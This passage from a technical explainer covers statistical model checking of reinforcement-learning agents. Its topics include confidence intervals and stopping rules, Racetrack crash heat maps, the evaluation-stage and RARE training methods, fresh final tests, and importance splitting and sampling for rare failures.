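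With no collisions in 249,000 runs, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit would be about 0.0015%. The printed standard deviation of 0.0 is consistent with at most six collisions, which would raise the limit to about 0.005%. Either way, the agent collides very rarely. But if the collision probability had been the only property, PyDSMC could have stopped after 1,000 runs and returned the same [0.0; 0.0], even though the upper limit would then have been 0.37%.

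### Stopping once the interval is narrow enough

An engineer who knows the required precision but not the number of runs may want to simulate until the interval is narrow enough. The Chow–Robbins method does this with the normal interval, stopping when the half-width is at most ε. The interval's coverage approaches 1 − κ as ε approaches 0, but it can be lower for any particular ε.

The simulation can stop too early because the stopping rule depends on the results. If an agent crashes in 10% of its runs and the tool checks the interval after every run, there is an 81% chance that neither of the first two runs crashes. The interval is then [0, 0], which is narrow enough for any ε, and the simulation ends after two runs. Roohi, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *STMC* that most algorithms with a variance-based stopping rule need a minimum number of runs for this reason. PyDSMC lets the user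 set how many runs to collect between checks. With 100 runs between checks, an agent that crashes in 1% of its runs still has a 37% chance of reaching the first check without a crash.

Budde and colleagues show that replacing the normal interval with a sound one, Clopper–Pearson, does not repair the method. If the interval is checked after every run, its coverage can still be lower than stated, because its width depends on the estimate. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, compare such checking to repeating an experiment until the result looks right. They found the same error in most earlier work on a related problem, estimating the best achievable probability in an MDP with unknown transition probabilities, and conclude that it invalidates the correctness proofs in that work.

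The engineer can avoid the problem by computing the number of runs in advance or by using a two-step plan. In a two-step plan, the engineer could allocate 0.01 of κ to 1,000 preliminary runs. If 50 of them crash, the upper end of the 99% Clopper–Pearson interval for the crash probability is about 7%. Estimating that probability to within one percentage point with the remaining 0.04 then takes just under 3,000 more runs, for a total of about 4,000 instead of 9,701.

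A confidence sequence allows the engineer to check after every run, because the probability that any of its intervals, across all n, misses the true value is at most κ. An ordinary interval's guarantee holds only for one fixed n.

Imaginary bets can give an upper limit on the crash probability. To test whether it could be as high as 1%, a gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on clean runs, at odds that would be fair if the crash probability were exactly 1%. If it is 1% or more, the gambler has no advantage, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1/20, or 5%. The engineer can therefore rule out 1% as soon as the gambler reaches 20 units.

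If the gambler stakes everything on each run, 299 clean runs are enough, but a single crash takes all the money and ends the test. Staking half takes 595 clean runs, but a crash then only halves the money, and another 138 clean runs restore it. The engineer can stop at any time and for any reason. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses such sequences to test policies. Its proof holds only if the policy stays fixed during the test and was not trained on the test runs.

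### Relative error and yes-or-no questions

An error of one percentage point is small if the crash probability is 40%, but it makes the estimate useless if the probability is 0.2%. The engineer can instead specify a relative error, which *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) defines as a fraction of the true value. PyDSMC's default is ±5% of the estimate with 95% confidence. Under the normal approximation, achieving this takes about 1,500 runs for a crash probability of 50%, 152,000 for 1% and 1.5 million for 0.1%.

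For relative error, PyDSMC's sound method is EBStop, which decides after every run whether to stop. It estimates the error of the mean as

s × √(2L/n) + 3RL/n,

where R is the difference between the largest and smallest possible results, and L is a slowly growing logarithm that spreads κ over all the checks. The first term is small when results vary little. The second keeps the interval from collapsing to zero when all results so far are equal. If an agent never crashes, EBStop never stops, because no error is a small enough fraction of zero. Chow–Robbins would stop at once, since a half-width of 0 is within 5% of 0.

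Sometimes the engineer only needs to know whether the crash probability is below a threshold such as 5%. Wald's sequential probability ratio test can answer this with far fewer runs. It compares two hypotheses, such as 4% and 6%, and updates the ratio of their likelihoods after every run until the ratio is high or low enough to choose one. With error probabilities of 5%, an agent that never crashes passes after 140 runs, and one that crashes in 1% of its runs passes after about 175 on average. If the true probability is between 4% and 6%, the test may give either answer. Roohi and colleagues describe a version that can also answer "too close".

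### Returns need correct bounds

A crash probability always lies between 0 and 1. A return can have a much wider range, and Hoeffding's formula becomes

n ≥ (b − a)² × ln(2/κ) / (2ε²),

where a and b are the smallest and largest possible returns. In Racetrack with a crash penalty of 50, returns lie between −50 and 100, so estimating the mean to within 1 point takes 41,500 runs.

With a fixed number of runs, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality (DKW) gives a narrower interval. Instead of the mean, it bounds the whole distribution of returns. With probability at least 1 − κ, the observed share of runs below any given return differs from the true share by at most

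Δ = √(ln(2/κ) / (2n)).

To get an upper limit for the mean, DKW replaces the lowest fraction Δ of the observed returns with b. To get a lower limit, it replaces the highest fraction Δ with a. The resulting interval is never wider than Hoeffding's and is at best half as wide.

Gros and colleagues used DKW on 10,000 games of Breakout, where returns can range from 0 to 864. The agent's mean discounted return was 1.55, with an interval of [1.52; 13.28]. Since Δ is about 1.36%, the upper limit is calculated by replacing the returns of the worst 136 games with 864, which adds 0.0136 × 864, or about 11.7, to the mean. Replacing the returns of the best 136 games with zeros gives the lower limit, which is only about 0.03 below the mean.

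A Student's-t interval for the same data would be about 1.54 to 1.56, roughly 700 times narrower. It would be too narrow if the agent very rarely achieved an extremely high score, but the DKW interval is wider than necessary here. An outcome with a probability of 1% would appear about 100 times in 10,000 games, so the absence of high scores is stronger evidence that they are rare than DKW takes into account.

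A tighter bound on the return would also help. The printed limit shows that Gros and colleagues used 864, the highest undiscounted score, as the bound on the discounted return too. If they could prove that no discounted return exceeds 50, for example, the upper limit would fall to about 2.2.

A bound that is too narrow is worse, because it removes the guarantee. For the driving task PGTG, an extended version of Racetrack, Gros and colleagues state that undiscounted returns lie between −100 and 150. But their reward rule gives the agent up to 100 for reaching subgoals and another 150 for crossing the goal line, so the maximum is 250. Their reported mean of 208.79 is also well above 150. They mark this result as sound, with an interval of [203.56; 214.0]. If they gave PyDSMC the printed bounds, the guarantee does not hold, although the interval may still be accurate.

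Their bounds for MountainCar have the opposite fault. They set the minimum return at −999, but the car loses at most 0.1 per step for at most 999 steps, so the true minimum is −99.9. The interval remains sound but requires more runs. EBStop needed 31,000 runs to estimate the undiscounted return, even though returns varied by only about half a point. With so little variation, the number of runs needed is roughly proportional to the range between the bounds, so the correct minimum should have reduced it to about 6,000.

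When returns have no known bound, no method can guarantee coverage for every distribution, because an outcome too rare to appear in the sample could be large enough to change the mean. Budde and colleagues give a model whose mean of 1 depends on an outcome with a probability of one in 1,000. With 500 runs, the chance of missing that outcome is 61%, and the 95% normal interval contained the true mean only about 39% of the time. Gros and colleagues assumed no bounds for the returns of Half Cheetah and the other simulated robots, so their intervals for those returns are not sound.

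If returns cannot be negative, we can still get a sound lower limit on the mean by replacing the highest share Δ of the returns with 0 and averaging the result. On 44 test cases, Budde and colleagues found that the gap between this limit and the true mean shrank by a factor of 2.6 on average for each tenfold increase in runs.

The lower tail of the distribution is often more useful than its mean. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses the DKW band to estimate quantiles, such as the return that the worst 30% of runs do not exceed. It also estimates the average return over those runs. In one example the mean had no finite upper limit, but 100 runs placed the 30% quantile between 9 and 11. The same band covers all these quantities, so estimating more of them does not use up more of κ.

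### What PyDSMC selects

PyDSMC chooses a method from the kind of property, the stopping rule, and whether the user asks for a sound method:

| Stopping rule | Property | Default method | Sound method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | Probability | Normal | Clopper–Pearson |
| Fixed number of runs | Mean with known bounds | Student's-t | DKW |
| Absolute error | Probability | Chow–Robbins | Clopper–Pearson, planned in advance |
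| Absolute error | Mean with known bounds | Sequential Student's-t | Hoeffding |
| Relative error | Probability or mean with known bounds | As for absolute error | EBStop |
| Any | Mean without known bounds | Student's-t, fixed or sequential | None |

The default methods are not sound. Gros and colleagues include them because they are standard and require few runs, but recommend sound methods for safety-critical uses. To use a sound method, the user has to request it, supply the bounds, and mark which properties are probabilities. The crash property in their documentation has the sound option switched off, even though soundness matters most for this kind of property.

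Budde and colleagues measured the consequences for means. They took 44 combinations of model and property, and for each one calculated 5,000 intervals with a target of 95% coverage:

| Method | Lowest coverage | Average coverage | Cases significantly below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 1,000 runs | 90.8% | 94.6% | 10 |
| Student's-t, 1,000 runs | 90.2% | 94.7% | 9 |
| Chow–Robbins | 72.3% | 93.7% | 16 |
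| DKW, 1,000 runs | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0 |

The fixed-run defaults therefore usually come close to their stated confidence, and the largest shortfalls come from stopping early. However, these models were not neural agents, and an engineer cannot know in advance whether a new agent will resemble the easy cases or the hard ones. For probabilities, there is little reason to risk a shortfall, because the Clopper–Pearson interval adds little work.

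PyDSMC is not unusual in this respect. In the same survey, ten tools could keep running until they had estimated a probability to a given precision, but only two of them used a sound method by default. Both used the Okamoto bound, which requires more runs than necessary. Budde and colleagues have since made Clopper–Pearson the default for estimating probabilities in modes, the tool used for the Racetrack experiments.

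### Independent runs

All these formulas assume that runs are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the others once the agent and environment are fixed. Steps within a run are not independent, since a car going too fast at one step is likely to be going too fast at the next. The sample size is therefore the number of runs, not steps.

Reusing random seeds breaks the assumption that runs are independent. If a program repeats the same ten seeds 100 times and everything else is deterministic, its 1,000 runs contain only ten different results, and an interval calculated for 1,000 independent runs is about ten times too narrow. PyDSMC gives each parallel copy of the environment its own seed.

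Information can also leak from one run to the next. Gymnasium's NormalizeObservation wrapper, used in the PyDSMC documentation's example, rescales the agent's inputs using a running mean and variance. Unless the user freezes these statistics, earlier runs change how inputs are scaled in later ones, so the agent is not quite fixed.

Some dependence between runs is useful. Roohi and colleagues pair runs that tend to have opposite results, for example by using a random number u in one and 1 − u in the other, so that errors partly cancel. A more elaborate version, which spreads thousands of runs evenly over the possible random numbers, needed less than a third as many runs on average. It requires control over how the simulator draws its random numbers and a statistical test designed for dependent runs.

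### Many estimates at once

A 95% guarantee applies to one interval. If an engineer calculates 20 independent intervals with exactly 95% coverage, the probability that at least one misses the true value is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Gros and colleagues report 33 intervals for their eight PyDSMC agents, each with κ = 0.05. Even with exact coverage, an average of 1.65 of them would miss.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides κ by the number of intervals. If each of m intervals has an error probability of at most κ/m, the probability that at least one interval misses the true value is at most the sum of these, which is κ. This holds even when the intervals depend on one another, as they do when the crash probability and the goal probability are estimated from the same runs.

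Suppose an engineer estimates the crash probability for each of 300 start cells, with an error bound of one percentage point. At κ = 0.05 per cell, on average up to 15 estimates could be off by more than that. For all 300 to be within one percentage point with 95% probability, each cell needs κ = 0.05/300. By the Okamoto bound, this raises the number of runs per cell from 18,445 to 46,964, about two and a half times as many.

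When each cell has its own runs, the intervals are independent, so the engineer can use the Šidák correction, which sets the confidence of each interval to 0.95^(1/300). Each cell would then need only about 130 fewer runs than with the Bonferroni correction. In *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) also find the gain slight and use Bonferroni throughout, partly because it makes it easier to divide κ unevenly.

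The same correction works for comparing agents. If the engineer tests 100 checkpoints with a failure probability of κ/100 each, the guarantee covers all 100 intervals together, including the interval of the highest-scoring checkpoint. That checkpoint's estimate may still be too high, but the guarantee limits the error to the interval's margin.

The engineer often doesn't know in advance how many agents will need testing, because each failed test leads to more training and another test. D'Argenio and colleagues handle a similar problem by giving each new batch a fixed fraction of the remaining κ. With a fraction of one half and a total of 0.05, the first agent's test gets 0.025, the second 0.0125 and the third 0.00625. The sum never exceeds 0.05, however many agents follow. By the Okamoto bound, testing the tenth agent with an error bound of one percentage point requires about 53,000 runs,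 compared with about 22,000 for the first.

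## What evaluation found on Racetrack, and how it was fed back into training

With DSMC, an engineer can start the car anywhere in a formal model and estimate how often it crashes from there. In a 2022 study, Gros and colleagues tested trained agents from every free cell of three tracks, Barto-small, Barto-big and Ring. The car started each run at rest, and each acceleration had a 20% chance of failing, as in training. A run ended at the goal, in a crash or after 10,000 steps. For each cell, the modes model checker simulated enough runs that its estimate had less than a 5% chance of being off by more than one percentage point. Gros and colleagues then coloured the cells by result to make a heat map of each track.

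### Where the highest-scoring drivers crash

The agent tested on each map was the one with the highest training return, so anyone choosing by return would have picked it. On Barto-small, the agent's crash probability was below 10% from most cells, but on Barto-big and Ring it was above 50% over large parts of the track.

The risk generally grew with distance from the goal, as expected, since longer drives have more corners. But the heat maps also showed local weak spots. On Barto-small, for example, the left turn just before the goal was relatively dangerous.

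Sampling error can't explain differences this large. The stated precision may be slightly optimistic, because modes varied the number of runs from cell to cell instead of using a fixed number, such as the one the Okamoto bound gives. Stopping rules that depend on the results can miss the true value more often than they should. A few cells could therefore be off by more than a percentage point, but that would not make a safe region look like one where most runs crash.

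Every test run began with the car at rest, so the maps don't show the risk for a car already moving. A car that passes through the same cell at speed during a race may be much more likely to crash from there.

### A more slippery road

An agent may crash often because it drives badly or because the track makes crashes hard to avoid. To separate these causes, Gros and colleagues compared an agent's probability of reaching the goal on Barto-big with the highest achievable probability, which they calculated with the exact model checker mcsta. An agent can't raise this probability by standing still. The comparison was a stress test in which accelerations failed 50% of the time, up from 20% in training.

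A driver who brakes one step early can survive one failed attempt but not two in a row. The probability of two failures in a row is 4% on the ordinary road and 25% on the more slippery one.

The agent failed the test. Its probability of reaching the goal matched the best achievable value only near the goal line and was well below it elsewhere. Even the best possible driver could not always reach the goal, so some failures were unavoidable. Gros and colleagues leave the conclusion to the engineer, who could decide the test is too strict or reject the agent and ask for more training.

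The calculated optimum for the slippery road, where acceleration fails 50% of the time, is also a lower bound on the optimum for the ordinary road, where it fails 20% of the time. A driver on the ordinary road could reproduce the slippery conditions by coasting with probability 3/8 at each step, since 0.8 × 5/8 = 0.5. If an agent on the ordinary road reaches the goal less often than that bound, its failures can't all be due to the track.

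### What the training curve missed

On Barto-big, the training curve peaked after 90,000 training runs. Gros and colleagues compared that agent with the one from 70,000 runs. The additional training had slightly raised the return and had raised the goal probability over the map as a whole, but in an area near the start of the track, the goal probability had dropped below 25%.

An average can hide a change like this. Suppose an agent reaches the goal 80% of the time from every cell. After more training, it reaches the goal 88% of the time from nine tenths of the cells but only 20% of the time from the rest. Its average rises to 81.2%, even though it now usually fails from a tenth of the cells.

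Where an agent does badly also matters. These agents trained from random places on the map, so an engineer could learn little from their returns about races from the starting line. An engineer who intended to race from there would have had good reason to look closely at the area where the 90,000-run agent did worst.

This comparison shows that a checkpoint can have the highest return and still have a serious local fault. It covers only two checkpoints, which is too few to establish that longer training usually causes such damage. Gros and colleagues suggest training the agent further in the affected area.

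The heat maps also showed that the Ring driver that always trained from the starting line had learned nothing useful about the top part of the track. During training, it first reached the goal by the bottom route, then kept to that route and did not explore the other one. The driver that trained from random starting places did not have this gap.

Ignoring the top route is a problem only if the car has to start somewhere other than the starting line or something pushes it off the bottom route. The training curve couldn't show this weakness because almost all of the driver's returns came from the bottom route.

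### What the tests cost

Gros and colleagues tested how the computation required grows with the size of the problem by dividing each cell of Barto-big into N × N smaller ones, with N up to 5. At N = 5, the grid grew from 990 cells, including walls, to 24,750, and the number of states grew from millions to almost 150 million. They trained and tested five agents at each size.

The average number of runs per cell barely grew with map size and depended more on which agent was being tested. The time per cell grew roughly in proportion to map size because the car needed more steps to reach the goal. Testing the whole map took much longer because the largest version has 25 times as many starting cells.

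Agents of middling quality took the longest to test. Gros and colleagues saved agents after 5,000 to 25,000 training runs on the original map, and found that testing was quick for the least trained, slow for those in between and quick again for the best. The normal interval from the previous section explains why. For an error bound of one percentage point, it needs about

n = 38,416 × p × (1 − p)

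runs, where p is the goal probability. That is about 9,600 runs for an agent that succeeds half the time, but only about 380 for one that succeeds in 1% or 99% of its runs. Poor agents also tend to crash early, which makes each run shorter.

The same pattern appeared within a single map. With N = 3, Gros and colleagues compared a good agent with a bad one. Near the starting line, the bad agent almost never reached the goal, so it was quicker to test. In the first bend, where it sometimes succeeded and sometimes crashed, testing it could take ten times as long as testing the good agent, and sometimes longer.

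The short hand-written driver needed more test runs than the trained network, because it drove less safely and its results varied more. This suggests that a neural network is not necessarily harder to test than ordinary code, but Gros and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, since they tried only one hand-written driver.

The scaling study used 158,377 processing hours, or about 18 years on a single processor, because of the number of agents, map sizes and starting cells. The heat maps for the original three tracks needed only a desktop computer with a four-core processor.

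### Pausing training to find weak regions

Once a heat map has shown where an agent is weak, the next step is to train it more there. A group that included Gros automated this in 2021 with DSMC evaluation stages. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023), by Gros, Groß and colleagues, then tested the method on more algorithms and a second task.

Training on Racetrack proceeds as follows:

1. Train the agent normally for 10,000 runs.
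2. Pause training, so that the weights stay fixed.
3. Take one representative start state from each region of the map. In Racetrack, every free cell is a region, and its representative is a car at rest in that cell.
4. Use DSMC to estimate the agent's expected return or goal probability from each representative, and scale the result to a score between 0 and 1.
5. Shift the training priorities towards regions with low scores.
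6. Train for another 10,000 runs, then go back to step 2.

With ten evaluation stages, the agent trains for 110,000 runs in total. The second task, crossing a MiniGrid grid with six moving obstacles, used three stages and 40,000 runs. In that task, a region contains every situation in which the agent is in a given cell, whichever way it faces and wherever the obstacles are.

There are two ways to carry out step 5. Evaluation-based initial distribution (EID) changes where training runs begin. If all regions were equally likely at first, the new probability of starting in region i is proportional to

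1 − E_i + 0.2,

where E_i is the region's score. For example, three regions with scores of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.2 have weights of 0.25, 0.4 and 1.0. About 61% of the next training runs would then start in the weakest region and 15% in the strongest. The constant 0.2 was not in the 2021 version. It ensures that even a region with a perfect score still gets some training, since networks can forget what they have learned if they stop practising it.

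Evaluation-based prioritized replay (EPR) changes which stored moves the network learns from, without changing the start states. It labels each move with the region where its run began, and draws moves more often from runs that began in weak regions. It only works for algorithms that store past moves, such as deep Q-learning.

An agent can learn from a reward that works well for training, while the evaluation stages measure its probability of reaching the goal and use that to decide where it practises.

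### Where evaluation stages helped

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* compares the method with standard deep Q-learning (DQN) and two other common algorithms, dueling DQN and advantage actor-critic (A2C). It also includes a version of DQN that replays moves with large prediction errors more often. The experiments use Barto-big and two new Racetrack maps, Maze and River, which have dead ends that the car can leave only by first driving away from the goal.

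When the stages measured return, they made DQN agents more consistent. The variance of returns across the cells of a map was up to about 40% lower than with the standard versions, and the average return rose slightly. The gains were clearest on Maze, the most complicated map. On River, a count of visited cells showed that training had concentrated on the difficult areas.

The results were more mixed when the stages measured goal probability:

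| Base algorithm | Task | Average over the map | Difficult areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Maze and River | Higher | Higher, mostly by a larger margin |
| DQN | Barto-big | No gain | Not reported |
| Dueling DQN | Maze | About the same | Higher |
| A2C | Barto-big | Higher | Not reported |
| A2C | River | About the same | Not reported |
| DQN | MiniGrid | Higher | Higher |
| Dueling DQN | MiniGrid | Higher with EPR, slightly lower with EID | Higher, especially with EPR |

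The pattern fits the method's purpose of improving the weakest regions rather than the average. However, the method can't make up for a poor training algorithm. On Maze, A2C agents failed to find the goal from most cells, and evaluation stages only enlarged the area from which they succeeded.

The agents on Barto-big may have had little room to improve. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* describes most of the DQN agents as near-optimal. Accelerations failed 50% of the time there, as in the 2022 study's stress test, but these agents had also trained with that failure rate. The 2022 agent's network also had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, so that agent probably failed the stress test because accelerations had failed less often during its training, not because its network was too small.

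Tuning the rewards for standard DQN made the comparison fairer, as did sharing random seeds across the methods, which made their first 10,000 training runs identical. But the results come from the best of several trainings, and the number is not given. The best result is a poor guide to what an engineer can expect from one attempt. Comparing best results also favours methods whose results vary more, since they tend to have a higher maximum even if the average is the same.

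Every method also had the same number of training runs, not counting those in the evaluation stages. On a hypothetical map with 300 free cells, estimating each goal probability to within five percentage points could take up to 385 runs per cell with the normal interval. Ten stages could then need more than a million evaluation runs, compared with 110,000 for training. An engineer with a slow simulator might get more from using that time for training.

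### Restarting in difficult places

Evaluation stages need start states that cover much of the map. If every race begins at the starting line, EID has almost no states to choose from. In the bachelor's thesis *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart*, Müller (2022) proposed saving some of the states the agent visits during training and using them as additional starts. Müller tried several ways of choosing these states, including picking them at random, by crashes or by how unfamiliar they were to the network.

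Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, developed this into a method called RARE, which they had first presented in 2024. It keeps an archive of saved states and alternates between training and evaluation. During training, each run goes through these steps:

1. Choose a start state, either one of the task's original ones or one from the archive.
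2. Restore the simulator to that state. If the simulator can't do this, a separate policy has to drive the agent there.
3. Run the agent and store its moves.
4. Add informative states from the run to the archive.
5. Update the network from the stored moves.

RARE has two tests for whether a state is informative. The first measures the mismatch between the network's value estimate for a state and the reward plus its estimate for the next state. A large mismatch suggests that at least one of the estimates is wrong. The second measures novelty by training another network to predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network. The trained network predicts badly for states it has rarely or never seen.

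After every 10,000 runs, training pauses for an evaluation stage:

1. Reduce the archive to a fixed size, keeping states that differ from one another. On the Racetrack maps, between 127 and 292 states remained.
2. Use DSMC to score the agent from every archived state and every original start.
3. Estimate how much the agent could still improve from each of these states.
4. Use the estimates to set new probabilities for start states or new priorities for stored moves.

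The possible improvement, called regret, is the difference between the best achievable score from a state and the agent's current score. RARE approximates the best achievable score with the best score that earlier evaluation stages found for similar states, or 1 if they found none. An exact model checker could calculate it for a small formal model, but RARE does not assume that one exists.

Using regret changes where the agent trains. Suppose the agent reaches the goal 30% of the time from state A, where the best score so far is 35%, and 60% of the time from state B, where the best is 90%. The earlier method would favour A because its score is lower. RARE favours B because the regret there is 30 percentage points, compared with 5 at A. If A lies in a narrow passage that even a perfect driver often fails to get through, training there would be largely wasted.

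The estimate can also be too low or too high. If no earlier agent has done well from A, the regret at A looks small even if a much better way of driving exists. RARE limits this problem by adding 0.2 to every regret, so that no state drops out of training. The regret can look too large when the best earlier score is too high, which can happen because that score is the highest of several noisy estimates.

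RARE also gives the task's original start states more weight while the agent does badly from them, and shifts weight towards the new starts in the archive as the agent improves. The printed formula for the start probabilities presumably contains a misprint, since the probabilities do not add up to 1, but the intended weights are clear.

### How RARE compared with other methods

Gros and colleagues compared RARE with DQN, DQN with prioritized replay, and Go-Explore, which restarts runs from rarely visited states. In their introductory example on one Racetrack map, the DQN agent reached the goal with probability 0.50, the Go-Explore agent with 0.65, and the RARE agent with 0.74.

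RARE also had higher returns and goal probabilities than the other methods on Maze and on Hansen-bigger, a map with a long route from start to goal. On a version of River with several easily reached goal lines, it performed about the same as most of the other methods. The largest difference was on a MiniGrid task where the agent has to open a door and avoid moving obstacles. Neither version of DQN ever found the goal, and Go-Explore reached it less often than RARE.

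Gros and colleagues also tested whether regret itself was responsible for any of the gains, by removing it from RARE and giving priority to states with low scores instead. The simplified version spent too much of its training in a narrow alley where even a perfect driver would often fail, and its agents reached the goal less often. This supports the idea that regret contributed to the gains, but they had designed the map specifically to show the effect, so we can't infer how much regret helps on an ordinary map.

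Their averages also leave out any agent that never reached the goal. If five of ten agents reached it in 80% of their runs and the other five never did, the reported average would be 80%, although the average over all ten would be 40%. The exclusion applies to every method, and without the number of failed trainings for each, a reader can't tell whether it favours RARE or its competitors.

### Beyond small grids

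RARE compares states by the distance between their numerical descriptions, so in principle it is not limited to grids. Scherer (2025) combined RARE with PPO and SAC in another bachelor's thesis, *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*. Scherer tested the result on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, after changing the software so that it could restore earlier states.

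In a task called Circle, RARE often improved the probability of survival and the length of runs, or made them vary less. The improvement was clearest with the task's original reward. Results for a second task, Goal, were preliminary. Scherer concludes that the benefit depends on the robot, the difficulty of the task, the reward and how well the standard algorithm already performs. RARE may help less here than on Racetrack, because these robots receive rewards throughout a run and can learn without first reaching a distant goal by chance.

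The evidence for all these methods is narrow. Nearly all of it comes from one research group in Saarbrücken. Timo Gros is an author of every paper in this line of work, and Müller and Scherer wrote their theses at the same university. Even the later PyDSMC paper has only one author from elsewhere. Most of the experiments use Racetrack or MiniGrid, where the network receives an exact description of the situation instead of a camera image. The Racetrack maps in the RARE experiments have at most about 300,000 states.

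The code for the scaling study is public, so other researchers could check the results, although Gros and colleagues acknowledge that repeating even a fraction of the study would take a lot of time. The 2022 study's findings are more secure, because a single agent with high returns and a dangerous region is enough to prove that high returns don't rule one out. The claim that evaluation stages or RARE produce better agents is about training methods, so supporting it would need many seeds and a wider range of tasks.

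### Why the final test needs new runs

Gros and colleagues suggest that engineers run the same tests as the people who approve the finished agent, and retrain if a test fails. This is a good way to find faults, but approval can't then depend on the same results.

Suppose an agent passes a test if it crashes in no more than 5% of 1,000 runs, and its true crash probability is 6%. It has about a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the engineer retrains it after each failure and the retraining leaves its crash probability unchanged, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is about 65%. The engineer would then present the lucky version with its passing score. That version would again have only a 10% chance of passing a second test on 1,000 new runs, and with 10,000 new runs the chance would be less than one in 100,000.

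A confidence interval assumes that the test runs did not influence which agent is being tested. Dividing κ among all the tests, as in the previous section, is a valid alternative to new runs, but the engineer has to plan for it and count every version.

When the best agent is chosen by its test score, that score tends to be too high, as with checkpoints on a training curve, and a less precise test makes the error larger. RARE's evaluation stages measure goal probability on Racetrack with an error bound of five percentage points, which is precise enough to decide where to train next. For the results in their paper, Gros and colleagues evaluated the agents separately with a bound of one point.

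A more basic problem is that scores from an evaluation stage describe an earlier agent. On the Racetrack schedule, the tenth and last stage takes place after 100,000 training runs, and the agent then trains for another 10,000. In the 2022 study, 20,000 additional runs ruined an agent's driving near the start while its average improved. The last heat map could therefore miss a fault that the final 10,000 runs introduce.

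A proper final test begins after the weights are frozen. Before looking at any results, the engineer chooses the property to test, the start states, the number of runs and the pass mark. The simulator then uses new random seeds, and the engineer reports the result whatever it is. If the agent fails, the engineer can use its crashes as training examples, but the next version needs a new set of runs. In a simulator, the new runs take only computing time, whereas a researcher who has used up a fixed set of test photographs would have to collect more.

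The test conditions that must be new depend on the claim being tested. New random steering failures are enough for an agent that will only race on Barto-big, even if it has trained from every cell of the map. To claim that an agent can drive on tracks it has never seen, the engineer has to test it on tracks that were not used to train or choose it.

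## Failures that the sampled runs can miss

Even a test on new runs can miss a failure. Enough additional runs will eventually show a rare failure, unless it happens only in conditions that the test leaves out.

### How many runs a rare failure takes

To be 95% confident that an agent crashes in fewer than one run in a million, an engineer needs about 3 million runs without a crash. This follows from the rule of three. A test that allows one crash needs about 4.7 million runs.

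An agent that meets the requirement can easily fail such a test. One that crashes once in 2 million runs has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million runs without a crash. To have a 95% chance, it would need a crash rate of about one in 58 million.

Estimating a rare crash rate p, instead of just bounding it, takes even more runs. To get within 5% of the true value with 95% confidence, the normal approximation requires

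n ≈ (1.96 / 0.05)² × (1 − p) / p ≈ 1,537 / p.

For a crash rate of 1 in 10,000, this is about 15 million runs. At one second each, these runs would take a single processor almost six months. The formula also implies that the sample has to contain about 1,537 crashes, however rare they are.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a policy for Go2, a four-legged robot, that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, or once every 2,800 runs on average. Estimating that rate to within about 20% takes about 100 failures, which would require about 280,000 runs. If a physical robot failed at the same rate, 50 trials would have a 98% chance of showing no failure.

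Exact model checking does not have this problem, as the bridge example showed, but it requires a model small enough to explore. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), a survey, puts the failure probabilities of highly reliable systems between 10⁻³ and 10⁻²⁰ or lower. It also describes importance splitting and importance sampling, two ways to simulate larger models more efficiently.

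### Importance splitting

Importance splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Suppose a Racetrack driver brakes so early that it hits a certain wall only if eight braking attempts in a row fail. Each attempt fails with probability 0.2, so the crash probability is 0.2⁸, or about 2.6 in a million. Ordinary simulation would produce one such crash in about 390,000 runs. With splitting, the engineer proceeds as follows:

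1. Simulate 1,000 runs up to the first braking attempt. In about 200 of them the attempt fails. Save the state of the car in each of these.
2. Start 1,000 new simulations from the saved states. In about 200 of them the next attempt fails too. Save those states.
3. Repeat until the eighth attempt.
4. Multiply the eight observed shares.

The calculation uses the rule for conditional probabilities,

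P(crash) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × … × P(L₈ | L₇),

where L_k means that the run has reached level k, here k failed attempts in a row. The engineer needs only 8,000 short simulations, and the standard error is about 18% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about 12 million runs for the same precision.

The levels are obvious in this example, but in general the engineer has to supply an importance function, which gives each state a number. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) explains that a higher number should mean a higher probability of reaching the rare event from that state. The engineer also chooses the thresholds at which to split runs, and *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that efficiency depends strongly on this choice. The procedure above is a version of Fixed Effort. Another method, RESTART, splits a run into several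 copies when it rises to a higher level and merges them when they fall back.

A poor importance function can make the estimate very unreliable. Suppose the function measures closeness to the nearest wall, but the agent's rare crashes begin with a wrong turn in the middle of the road. The simulations then multiply near the walls, where the agent copes well, and few explore the wrong turns. Most estimates would be too low, and a few would be far too high.

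*Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* derives its importance functions automatically, but it needs a formal model of the system. For a neural-network agent in an ordinary simulator, the engineer usually has to guess which states are dangerous. The agent's own value estimates could help, but they may be wrong in the same states where the agent makes mistakes.

Splitting also needs a simulator that can restore intermediate states, as RARE does, because the algorithms repeatedly start simulations from them (*Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers*, 2015). The run must also have some randomness left after the restart. If the starting position is the only random part of a task and the agent always takes its highest-rated action, every copy of a run will end the same way.

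### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common by changing the probabilities in the simulation, then corrects for the change. For example, the engineer could let braking fail 60% of the time instead of 20%. Eight failures in a row then have a probability of 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%, so 10,000 runs contain about 168 crashes. Each crash counts as (0.2 / 0.6)⁸, or about 0.00015, which is the ratio of its real probability to its simulated one. The average over all runs is again about 2.6 in a million, with a standard error of about 8% of that value.

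In general, if the engineer draws runs from a changed distribution q instead of the real distribution p, the estimate is

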